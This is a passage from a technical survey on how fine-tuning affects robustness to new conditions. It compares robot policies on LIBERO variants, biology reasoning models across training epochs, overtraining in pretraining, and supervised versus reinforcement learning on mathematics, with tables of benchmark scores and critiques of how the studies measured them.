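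The training data made the instruction largely redundant. If a scene always goes with one task, a policy can tell what to do from the picture. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. *VLA-RETAIN* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 58% of reworded Goal tasks, compared with at least 95% in each of the other suites.

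Some of the reported failures to follow instructions may come from the test software. LIBERO-PRO's standard code reads the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so a policy may receive the old instruction and fail for following it. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent retest in which π0.5 succeeded on 4% of changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the correct one. This problem doesn't affect the results for moved objects, because the original instruction is still correct.

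### Newer policies

By late 2026, some policies fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO were much more robust. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, a model built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B. It succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and, without extra training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 changed tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The original OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. ABot-M0 did well with new lighting (94.92%) and backgrounds (94.05%), but was still weakest with changes to the camera position (65.67%) and the robot's starting position (60.77%).

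Training on LIBERO doesn't inevitably cause either weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the standard tasks and 96.2% with changed starting positions, after training on the official demonstrations without large-scale robot pretraining. *StellaVLA* (2026) reaches 85.1% on LIBERO-Plus with a policy that receives a structured demonstration as part of its input. The demonstration helped a lot with new camera views but added only 0.1 points when the layout changed, because it then described the wrong positions. Progress has been uneven. *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, scores 69.2%, and *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven earlier models with totals from 15.6% to 73.2%. Scores vary this much among models trained on the same tasks, so the narrowness of the demonstrations can't be the only cause of fragility.

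Policies that score equally on the standard tasks can differ in how well they handle disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three strengths, including blurred images, distracting instructions and delayed movements. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95.00% of undisturbed episodes, but GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38% of disturbed episodes and AVA-VLA in 49.67%. Each undisturbed score comes from only 200 episodes, so the two models' true undisturbed success rates could differ by a few points. Still, these policies don't seem to follow the close linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs found in many image classifiers.

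The models differed even more in their individual weaknesses. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its normal rate. Evidently the policy doesn't simply ignore language, though the words often affect its movements in ways the user doesn't intend. Chen and colleagues did not test whether pretraining, fine-tuning or model design caused the differences.

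### Whether fine-tuning caused the weakness

All these scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning made the policies less robust. The pretrained model often can't do the task at all, just as an image network can't classify images without a trained final layer. In those cases, the comparison with another training method is the most useful of the three yardsticks.

Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned a general robot policy, π0-FAST-DROID, to wipe a whiteboard or put dishes in a rack, using about 50 and 100 demonstrations, respectively, from a single setting. On real robots, policies fine-tuned with standard methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in that setting, but only 30–50% on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera views.

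They then averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Wortsman and colleagues had done with CLIP. Success in the new settings rose to almost 80% for the whiteboard and more than 60% for the dishes, better than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned policy. The researchers chose the proportions of the average using one unfamiliar scene and tested the result on two others. So the original weights could help make the new skill more robust, but ordinary fine-tuning lost this benefit. The improvement was larger when the original policy had been trained on more robot data.

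Fine-tuning also made the policy worse at tasks it had already learned. In simulation, Yadav and colleagues started with a policy trained on 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on new ones, using about 45 demonstrations for each. The longer they fine-tuned it, the worse it did on 20 of the old tasks. With enough training, it could even get worse at the new task in the familiar setting, probably because it couldn't recover from small mistakes that didn't appear in the demonstrations.

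*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with an industrial robot arm, describes an extreme case. OpenVLA quickly reached perfect accuracy on its fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, it responded differently to examples the researchers had checked beforehand, and its output depended little on the image. The researchers used no validation data during training, and the perfect training score did not reveal the problem.

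Practising the same narrow tasks through reinforcement learning evidently did not make the policy more robust, but it did little further damage. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning in the simulator. Fei and colleagues measured 97.5% for RIPT-VLA on standard LIBERO and 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 97.1% and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Training for one change and testing the others

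An obvious remedy is to train on the expected changes. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations and raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training views differed from the test views by only about 5°. Success with new starting positions, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

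Xu and colleagues tested whether such training makes models less successful under other kinds of change. They took five models that their developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO and trained only the visual part further, on either new camera views or noisy images. They compared each model with its earlier version on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes. The table gives the differences in success rate in percentage points, where "others" means the six kinds of change that the extra training did not target.

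| Model | Camera training: camera | Others, mean | Others, worst | Noise training: noise | Others, mean | Others, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +19.8 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | −3.9 | +10.2 | −1.3 | −4.1 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −12.4 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −6.0 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 | +45.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | −10.7 | +32.8 | −2.2 | −4.2 |

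Average success under the other changes fell in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those it fell by more than the choice of tasks would explain. Success with reworded instructions fell in nine cases, although the training did not alter the language part. The language and action parts had learned to work with the old visual features, so changing those features can disrupt the whole policy.

General forgetting doesn't explain most of this, because on the standard LIBERO tasks every model stayed within 4 points of its earlier score except NORA-1.5 after camera training, which lost 13.4. The losses on other changes were usually smaller than the gain on the targeted one, and overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose in seven of the ten cases. A robot whose camera angle often changes may well be better off with camera training. But the models had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the experiment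 can't show how much robustness they lost in that earlier training.

Xu and colleagues also trained all five models on a mixture of five of the seven kinds of change, leaving out changes to the robot's starting position and the object layout. Every model did better overall than it had after training on only one kind, but each still became worse on at least one of the seven. InternVLA-A1.5 started with one of the highest overall scores and finished 2.1 points lower.

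Averaging the old and new visual weights worked better for the two models tested with it. When the new weights made up three-quarters of the average, X-VLA's gain on camera changes shrank from 69.4 to 59.8 points, but its average loss on the other changes disappeared. A penalty for altering important visual features was less reliable. It turned X-VLA's average loss on the other changes into a gain of 1.2 points but made OpenVLA-OFT 23.1 points worse on them.

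## Biology models whose accuracy on new cases peaks before their benchmark accuracy

The robot experiments mostly tested finished policies, so they don't show when during fine-tuning the weaknesses appeared. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100 models that answer questions about DNA, gene activity and proteins, tracking accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases during training.

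Most of the models combine a Qwen3 language model, with 1.7 or 4 billion weights, and a network pretrained on biological data. That network converts a DNA sequence, for example, into vectors that the language model takes as input alongside the question. Fesser and colleagues kept it fixed and fine-tuned the language model with LoRA on three tasks:

- In the DNA task, the model compares a stretch of DNA with a mutated version, reads a description of the molecular pathway involved and names the resulting disease. The OOD questions concern pathways absent from training.
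- In the RNA task, it chooses the best drug target from five genes for a given disease and cell type. Training covered four diseases, and the OOD questions concern a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma.
- In the protein task, it predicts what a protein does. The OOD proteins come from two species absent from training.

Fesser and colleagues consider biology a hard test because an unfamiliar pathway or disease may work by a different mechanism, whereas a new mathematics problem often has the same structure as earlier ones.

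### Accuracy epoch by epoch

The table gives the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-weight model on the DNA task after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same examples.

| Epochs of SFT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pathways (ID) | 56.2 | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Unfamiliar pathways (OOD) | 57.6 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 68.7 |

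Between epochs 4 and 16, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on familiar pathways and fell by 3.3 on unfamiliar ones. By epoch 32 it had fallen on both, so the last part of the decline looks like ordinary overfitting. Andreassen and colleagues found a similar peak in image models, but in effective robustness rather than raw out-of-distribution accuracy.

After 32 epochs, the model was less accurate on unfamiliar pathways than at some earlier checkpoints, but it still scored 11 points higher than before fine-tuning. Most of the gain on new cases came in the first few epochs, and further training then removed about a third of it.

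### The cost of choosing by benchmark score

Developers usually save several checkpoints and keep the one with the best score on familiar data. For the DNA model above, that is epoch 16, well past the OOD peak. The next table applies the same rule to all six combinations of task and model, using Fesser and colleagues' test scores. The protein scores, shown out of 100, are F_max rather than accuracy. F_max combines the share of predicted functions that are right with the share of true functions that the model finds.

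| Task and model size | Epoch with best ID score | OOD score at that epoch | Best OOD score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7B | 16 | 70.3 | 73.6 (epoch 4) | 3.3 |
| DNA, 4B | 4 | 75.5 | 75.5 (epoch 4) | 0 |
| RNA, 1.7B | 4 and 16 (tie) | 54.7 and 56.1 | 56.8 (epoch 8) | 2.1 or 0.7 |
| RNA, 4B | 16 | 59.4 | 62.7 (epoch 8) | 3.3 |
| Protein, 1.7B | 8 | 26.1 | 27.8 (epoch 4) | 1.7 |
| Protein, 4B | 8 | 34.2 | 36.4 (epoch 2) | 2.2 |

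The rule clearly picked a checkpoint past the out-of-distribution peak in four of the six cases, and the loss in out-of-distribution accuracy was never more than 3.3 points. Fesser and colleagues write that in-distribution performance consistently takes longer to peak, but the larger DNA model reached both peaks at epoch 4.

The drop in accuracy can be much larger for a different kind of new case. When the researchers held out three cell types instead of a disease, the smaller RNA model's accuracy on them fell from 60.8% after one epoch to 41.2% after eight. Its ID accuracy rose from 54.7% to 62.7%, so choosing the epoch by ID accuracy would have lowered OOD accuracy by almost 20 points. The OOD test had only 102 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

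A developer could set aside a whole disease or pathway and use it to choose the checkpoint. This helps only if the set-aside cases resemble later ones. For example, the smaller RNA model did best on the unfamiliar disease after eight epochs but best on the unfamiliar cell types after one.

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found the same selection problem in CLIP-type models. They fine-tuned six models on ImageNet with four training methods each, and kept the checkpoint that best matched ImageNet photographs to category names. They also tested whether the models could match a picture to a description that left out the category name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of features.

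This ability peaked before the chosen checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases on three collections of birds and butterflies that the models had not trained on. In 54 of those 65, the score had fallen by more than half a point by that checkpoint. The drops were small, with medians between 1.2 and 1.7 points for the four methods. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because each case comes from a single training run and the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high by luck. But the ability peaked early in only 11 of 24 cases on ImageNet itself, which suggests that the early peak on unfamiliar collections is real.

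In a related set of 78 cases, the score fell more when the weights had moved further between the peak and the chosen checkpoint (correlation 0.50). For one model, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights restored part of the lost score, so fine-tuning had not permanently erased the ability.

### More examples, or reinforcement learning

Fesser and colleagues recommend adding new examples rather than repeating the same ones. In the protein task, they trained models for one epoch on 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The smaller model's OOD score rose from 12.2 to 22.2 and the larger model's from 23.7 to 30.8, and both levelled off without a clear decline. Repeating the same examples for more epochs eventually lowered both models' scores.

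The single-epoch runs were short, which weakens the comparison with the repeated runs. According to the main text, the repeated runs used 20,000 examples, as did the longest single-epoch run, so that run was only as long as their first epoch, when OOD scores were still rising. An appendix instead says the repeated runs used a fifth of the data, which would make the comparison fairer. Repeating the data a few times also produced higher OOD scores (27.8 and 36.4) than any single-epoch run.

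Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a larger effect. On the DNA task, the smaller model scored 72.5% on unfamiliar pathways after eight epochs of SFT and 81.5% after 16 further epochs of reinforcement learning. The larger model went from 75.5% to 83.8%. Both final scores were well above the best that SFT alone had reached, and in-distribution accuracy also rose. The out-of-distribution gain during reinforcement learning is given in the paper's text as about 5 points for DNA and up to 8 for proteins, but its tables show about 10 for DNA and up to 27 for proteins.

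Part of the gain may come from more answers containing a readable final choice. Before reinforcement learning, 20.9% of the smaller RNA model's answers about the unfamiliar disease had none. The model got 54.7% of all the questions right, which is 69% of those with a readable answer. After 16 epochs of reinforcement learning, it got 68.9% right, and every answer was readable in the checkpoints the researchers audited. If the questions with unreadable answers were no harder than the others, giving a readable choice every time could explain the model's whole improvement. Users would still get more correct answers, but the improvement would not show a better grasp of the new disease.

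Fesser and colleagues also split eight epochs between the two kinds of training. The table shows out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, including for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google.

| Task and model | 8 epochs of SFT | 8 epochs of RL | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3 | 61.8 | 78.1 (3 SFT, 5 RL) |
| DNA, Gemma 4 E2B | 67.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 (2 SFT, 6 RL) |
| RNA, Qwen3-1.7B | 56.8 | 66.2 | 77.7 (1 SFT, 7 RL) |
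| RNA, Gemma 4 E2B | 57.6 | 68.3 | 74.8 (3 SFT, 5 RL) |

They therefore recommend brief SFT followed by more reinforcement learning. Compared with SFT alone, the best mixture also raised ID accuracy in three of the four rows and lowered it by 4 points in the other (RNA with Qwen3-1.7B). But an epoch of reinforcement learning takes more computing than an epoch of SFT because the model writes eight attempts at each question, so the comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed amount of computing. The models were also small. The DNA and RNA results average three training runs, and the protein results come from one.

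### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Training before fine-tuning also affects how well a model handles new cases. When Fesser and colleagues first trained the smaller DNA model on 200,000 general biology documents, its out-of-distribution accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was 93.5%, compared with 72.4% without that training. They did not check the documents for overlap with the test questions, so some of the gain may come from facts the model had already read.

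More pretraining doesn't always help, however. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open language model, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of school science. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

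The checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of training. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. They then chose the best learning rate for each of six tasks, as a developer would. Very long pretraining still made the models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and worse at the task itself for two.

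They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time during pretraining, strongest first. Let σₙ be the strength of feature n, d the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise in the weights. Learning the feature changes the error of the noisy network by

> change in error ≥ (2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ.

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the error by up to 3. Learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06, because the feature contributes little and adds another way for noise to increase the error. Long pretraining adds more and more of these weak features.

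Fine-tuning can do the same without any noise. In this network, a feature that pretraining never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning. If the feature's correct strength for the pretraining data is 1, leaving it out gives an error of 1² = 1. If pretraining has learned the feature and fine-tuning then raises its strength to 3, the error is (3 − 1)² = 4. So whenever fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength, the network does worse on the pretraining data than if it had never learned the feature.

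The problem may be limited to very long pretraining of small models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had seen far fewer tokens per weight. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that forgetting grew throughout pretraining. It also examined whether lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. Sensitivity did not rise as expected in a 3-billion-weight model, though that run may have been too short to tell.

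Changes to pretraining may reduce the fragility. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a 1-billion-weight model and fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, improved results after fine-tuning at every learning rate. The version with the best pretraining score was not always the best after fine-tuning, so selecting a model by its score can go wrong at this stage too. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a pretraining method that favours weights that still work well after small changes.

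### Softening the switch to new data

Another remedy is to include some of the specialised data in pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models on web text, training them on a specialised collection such as writing about music, and then fine-tuning them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part of the specialised collection into the web text.

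After the music stage, models with and without early exposure predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry stage, those with early exposure had forgotten less about music. Across a wide range of training settings, they also had a better balance between retained performance on music and on general web text. With a fixed amount of music data, using all of it in the music stage gave the best result immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best result after the chemistry stage.

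In their linear model, early exposure lets the network form separate features for music, which later chemistry training does not change. Without these separate features, the network has to learn music by altering features it also uses for other text. The experiments used models of 135 million and 1 billion weights and measured prediction error, because models this small score close to chance on many tests. They tested forgetting of a learned subject, not performance on unfamiliar kinds of input.

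Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, change the start of fine-tuning instead. Their method, loss smoothing, begins with the pretraining objective and gradually replaces it with the new one:

> training loss = (1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · new-task loss, with α rising from 0 to 1.

They applied it to OLMo-1B checkpoints with between 1.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. With an abrupt switch to instruction data, checkpoints with more pretraining performed worse, as Springer and colleagues had found. With smoothing, performance held steady or improved as pretraining increased, and the checkpoint with the most pretraining did best on one of the two instruction datasets. Whether overtraining makes a model fragile therefore depends on the fine-tuning method. A simpler method, which gave pretraining data half the weight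 throughout fine-tuning, also reduced the damage.

Patil and colleagues give exact figures for an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one DomainNet style at a time.

| Method | Accuracy on the new style | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 75.9 | 14.0 |
| Smoothing over the first 10% of training | 76.2 | 68.3 |
| Smoothing over all of training | 76.4 | 83.9 |
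| Half the weight on ImageNet throughout | 76.2 | 83.9 |

Keeping the old ability did not reduce performance on the new task in this experiment. But the last three methods continued to train on ImageNet, so their high accuracy on it is unsurprising. The experiment also did not test the networks on other unfamiliar images, where Andreassen and colleagues had found that replay did not improve effective robustness. Smoothing also requires the original training data or a substitute, which a developer who fine-tunes another company's model may not have.

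## One language model trained only on mathematics, by imitation and by reinforcement

The biology models handled new cases best when a longer period of reinforcement learning (RL) followed brief SFT. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had made a broader claim in the title of their much-cited paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on two artificial tasks and then changed the rules. In one, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Under the new rules, RL improved performance and SFT made it worse.

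A new rule in a card game is a much smaller change than a new subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested the claim on more realistic tasks. They trained one copy of a model on mathematics by imitation and another by reinforcement, then tested both on programming, science and conversation.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

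The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights and no instruction tuning, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept only those with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of solution.

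For reinforcement learning, they used only the problems and their final answers. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 attempts at each problem. Training compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt i (1 or 0) with the rewards of the whole group:

> advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the problem has no effect on the model.

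Both kinds of training went through the problems about one and a half times. Reinforcement learning used over a million attempts, so it needed much more computing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used a learning rate 50 times higher. The table gives the percentage scores on all 12 tests.

| Test | Subject | Before | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
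| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
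| CoQA | Dialogue about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Durations and order of events | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved the score on every test, while SFT on long reasoning improved five scores and lowered seven. On AIME24 the two models were less than 4 points apart, so a developer who looked only at competition mathematics would have had little reason to prefer either. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a required title, they were almost 28 points apart.

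Since both models trained on the same problems, the narrow subject can't explain the loss by itself. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. In the SFT model's reply, 158 tokens ranked differently from how the original model would have ranked them, compared with 14 in the RL model's reply. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which suggests that the SFT model had learned to deliberate as if it were solving a mathematics problem, even when writing a short email. Huan and colleagues connect this to a general difference in how far the two methods move a model's outputs from the original ones.

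In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models of the same kind on separate skills, including calculation, recalling facts and listing all possible cases. The RL models stayed more balanced across skills. The SFT models improved a lot at some, often calculation or error checking, but became worse than the original model at others, such as listing cases or working through a process step by step. But neither kind of mathematics training transferred strongly to tasks that need little reasoning.

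### The transferability index

To compare models with different starting scores, Huan and colleagues divided the tests into three groups of four: mathematics, other reasoning (GPQA to HeadQA in the table) and non-reasoning tasks (CoQA to HaluEval). They defined a transferability index, which measures improvement in another group relative to improvement in mathematics:

> relative gain = average over a group's tests of (score after − score before) / score before
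>
> transferability index = 100 · (relative gain in the other group) / (relative gain in mathematics).

For non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning, −41.2 for SFT on long reasoning and −250.2 for SFT on direct answers. The direct-answer model had a much lower index than the long-reasoning SFT model even though it averaged higher on the non-reasoning tests, at 29.0% against 21.1%. Its index was lower because the formula divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was only 18% for this model, compared with 157% for the other SFT model. As that gain approaches zero, the size of the index approaches infinity, so the size can mislead, though the sign is still useful.

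A second problem is that low starting scores inflate percentage gains. ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 68.6% after SFT on long reasoning, which counts as a gain of 541%, while a fall from 29.7% to 21.9% in programming counts as a loss of only 26%. ACPBench therefore almost completely determines the index for other reasoning. The formula gives about 86 for SFT and 84 for reinforcement learning, which are practically equal, although the printed values are 68.6 and 79.6. The other three scores changed by an average of −1% after SFT and +26% after reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is clearer in the individual scores than in the index.

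The results table in the 2025 text also gives the RL model an average of 60.0% on other reasoning, but the model's four scores in that category average 51.0%. Its lead over SFT is therefore about 6 points, not the 15 implied by the stated average.

Some of the very low scores may also come from answers in the wrong format. The original model scored 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, probably below random guessing. On HaluEval, models decide whether or not content is invented, so guessing should score about 50%, but the SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. They must have either chosen the wrong option almost every time or, more plausibly, failed to answer in the expected format.

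The pattern across tests also suggests that the scoring affected the results. Huan and colleagues ran six tests with one evaluation program and six with another. SFT on long reasoning lowered five of the six scores from the first program but only two of the six from the second. The tests also differ in content, so the scoring may not explain this difference.

The CoQA scores raise the same doubt about the gains from reinforcement learning. The rise from 10.0% to 28.2% on this test accounts for most of the RL model's positive index on non-reasoning tasks. A model of this size should be able to answer many questions about a passage it has just read, so the low starting score probably reflects the form of its answers. On the other three non-reasoning tests, the RL model's scores rose by an average of 8%, while SFT on long reasoning lowered them by 59%. This is good evidence that reinforcement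 learning avoided the losses seen with SFT, but much weaker evidence that mathematics practice made the model better at conversation.

### A survey of public models

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models, most released by other developers. Their main comparison covers nine models trained by SFT and six trained by reinforcement learning (RL). All nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six RL models had a positive index. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, almost the same as the SFT model LIMO-32B at −6.7. The difference was smaller on other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models had a positive index.

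However, seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models without such tuning. An instruction-tuned model's scores can drop further on tests of instruction following and conversation, so the survey can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

One pair of models in the survey avoids this problem. Other researchers had trained General-Reasoner from Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, and Huan and colleagues trained an SFT counterpart on 232,000 examples covering mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. On non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model's index was −56.6, compared with +38.9 for the RL version. The SFT model lost ability on these tasks despite its broader training data, so adding subjects does not necessarily prevent the loss.

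Reinforcement learning on mathematics isn't always safe either, as the mixed results of Cheng and colleagues on other tasks showed.

### Eight epochs instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that such experiments often stop SFT too early. They also note that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, the written reasoning that current models produce before an answer. For their own experiments, they had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems, and again kept only the solutions with correct answers.

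After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base showed much the same pattern as before. Mathematics improved greatly, programming and science improved little, and instruction following got worse. But when training continued to eight epochs, scores on several tests fell at first, then rose above the original model's. IFEval rose from 64.2% to 68.9% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%.

The two teams' scores aren't directly comparable. For the same untrained model, Huan and colleagues report 60.4% on MATH500 and 35.7% on HaluEval, while Ren and colleagues report 77.8% and 54.7%. The next table therefore gives changes from each team's starting score, in percentage points. It includes a one-epoch run by Ren and colleagues that used smaller batches to match the number of update steps in the eight-epoch run.

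| Training | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan: SFT, 1.5 epochs | +24.6 | +39.0 | +13.3 | −7.8 | −26.9 | −33.4 |
| Huan: RL | +27.4 | +42.7 | +15.1 | +10.9 | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| Ren: SFT, 1 epoch, small batches | +15.1 | +33.3 | +2.7 | +7.9 | −4.4 | +20.5 |
| Ren: SFT, 8 epochs | +17.3 | +51.3 | +19.2 | +17.6 | +4.7 | +18.1 |

With enough training, SFT on mathematics also improved performance in science, programming and instruction following. It raised scores on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and IFEval more than reinforcement learning did in the earlier study, but the comparison is rough because the studies tested their models differently.

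Short training probably doesn't explain all of the earlier loss. The first SFT model had processed about 70,000 solutions, counting repeats, more than three times as many as a one-epoch run in the second study. Yet it lost 26.9 points on IFEval, against 4.4 for the small-batch run. Scoring may account for part of the difference. Ren and colleagues deleted the model's reasoning before checking whether the answer followed the instructions, a step that Huan and colleagues don't describe. A reply can hardly stay within a 100-word limit if the scoring program also counts several pages of reasoning. But scoring can't be the full explanation, because the SFT model trained on direct answers had no long reasoning to imitate and still scored only 41.4% on IFEval.

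### Why performance falls and then recovers

Early in SFT, the models began to write very long replies, and accuracy was often lowest when the replies were longest. Ren and colleagues found that models at this stage repeatedly explored approaches that led nowhere. Later, their replies became shorter and more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model first imitates the obvious features of long reasoning, such as its length, and only later learns to use it well. A developer can therefore use reply length as a rough sign that SFT is incomplete, even without test data from other subjects.

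The recovery was similar when the training solutions came from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, and results were fairly consistent across random seeds. Granite-4.1-8B-Base, a model from IBM, also got worse before it improved. Gemma3-27B-Base made large gains late in training, though its scores along the way were less regular.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from repetition or from more training steps. They trained one model eight times on about 2,500 examples and another once on 20,480 examples, with the same batch size and number of steps. The model trained on repeated examples did better on eight of nine tests, including AIME24 (61.7% against 48.0%) and IFEval (63.4% against 59.8%). Fesser and colleagues had recommended the opposite for biology models. Long mathematical solutions are harder to imitate than most short answers, so the useful number of repetitions may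 be higher. Eight passes through all 20,480 examples did better than either approach, so variety still helped.

Training can also go on too long. Sixteen epochs with a gradually falling learning rate caused no general decline. When the learning rate stayed constant for 16 epochs, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. Doubling that constant rate lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics, and the replies grew longer again. In this experiment, serious overfitting required many epochs at a high, constant learning rate, and stopping too early was an easier mistake to make.

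### The solutions matter as well as the problems

Ren and colleagues next varied the training data while keeping the other training settings the same. One version removed the long reasoning and kept only the final worked solution. Another paired the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection in which many solutions are short and some skip steps. A third replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

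| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Final solutions only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
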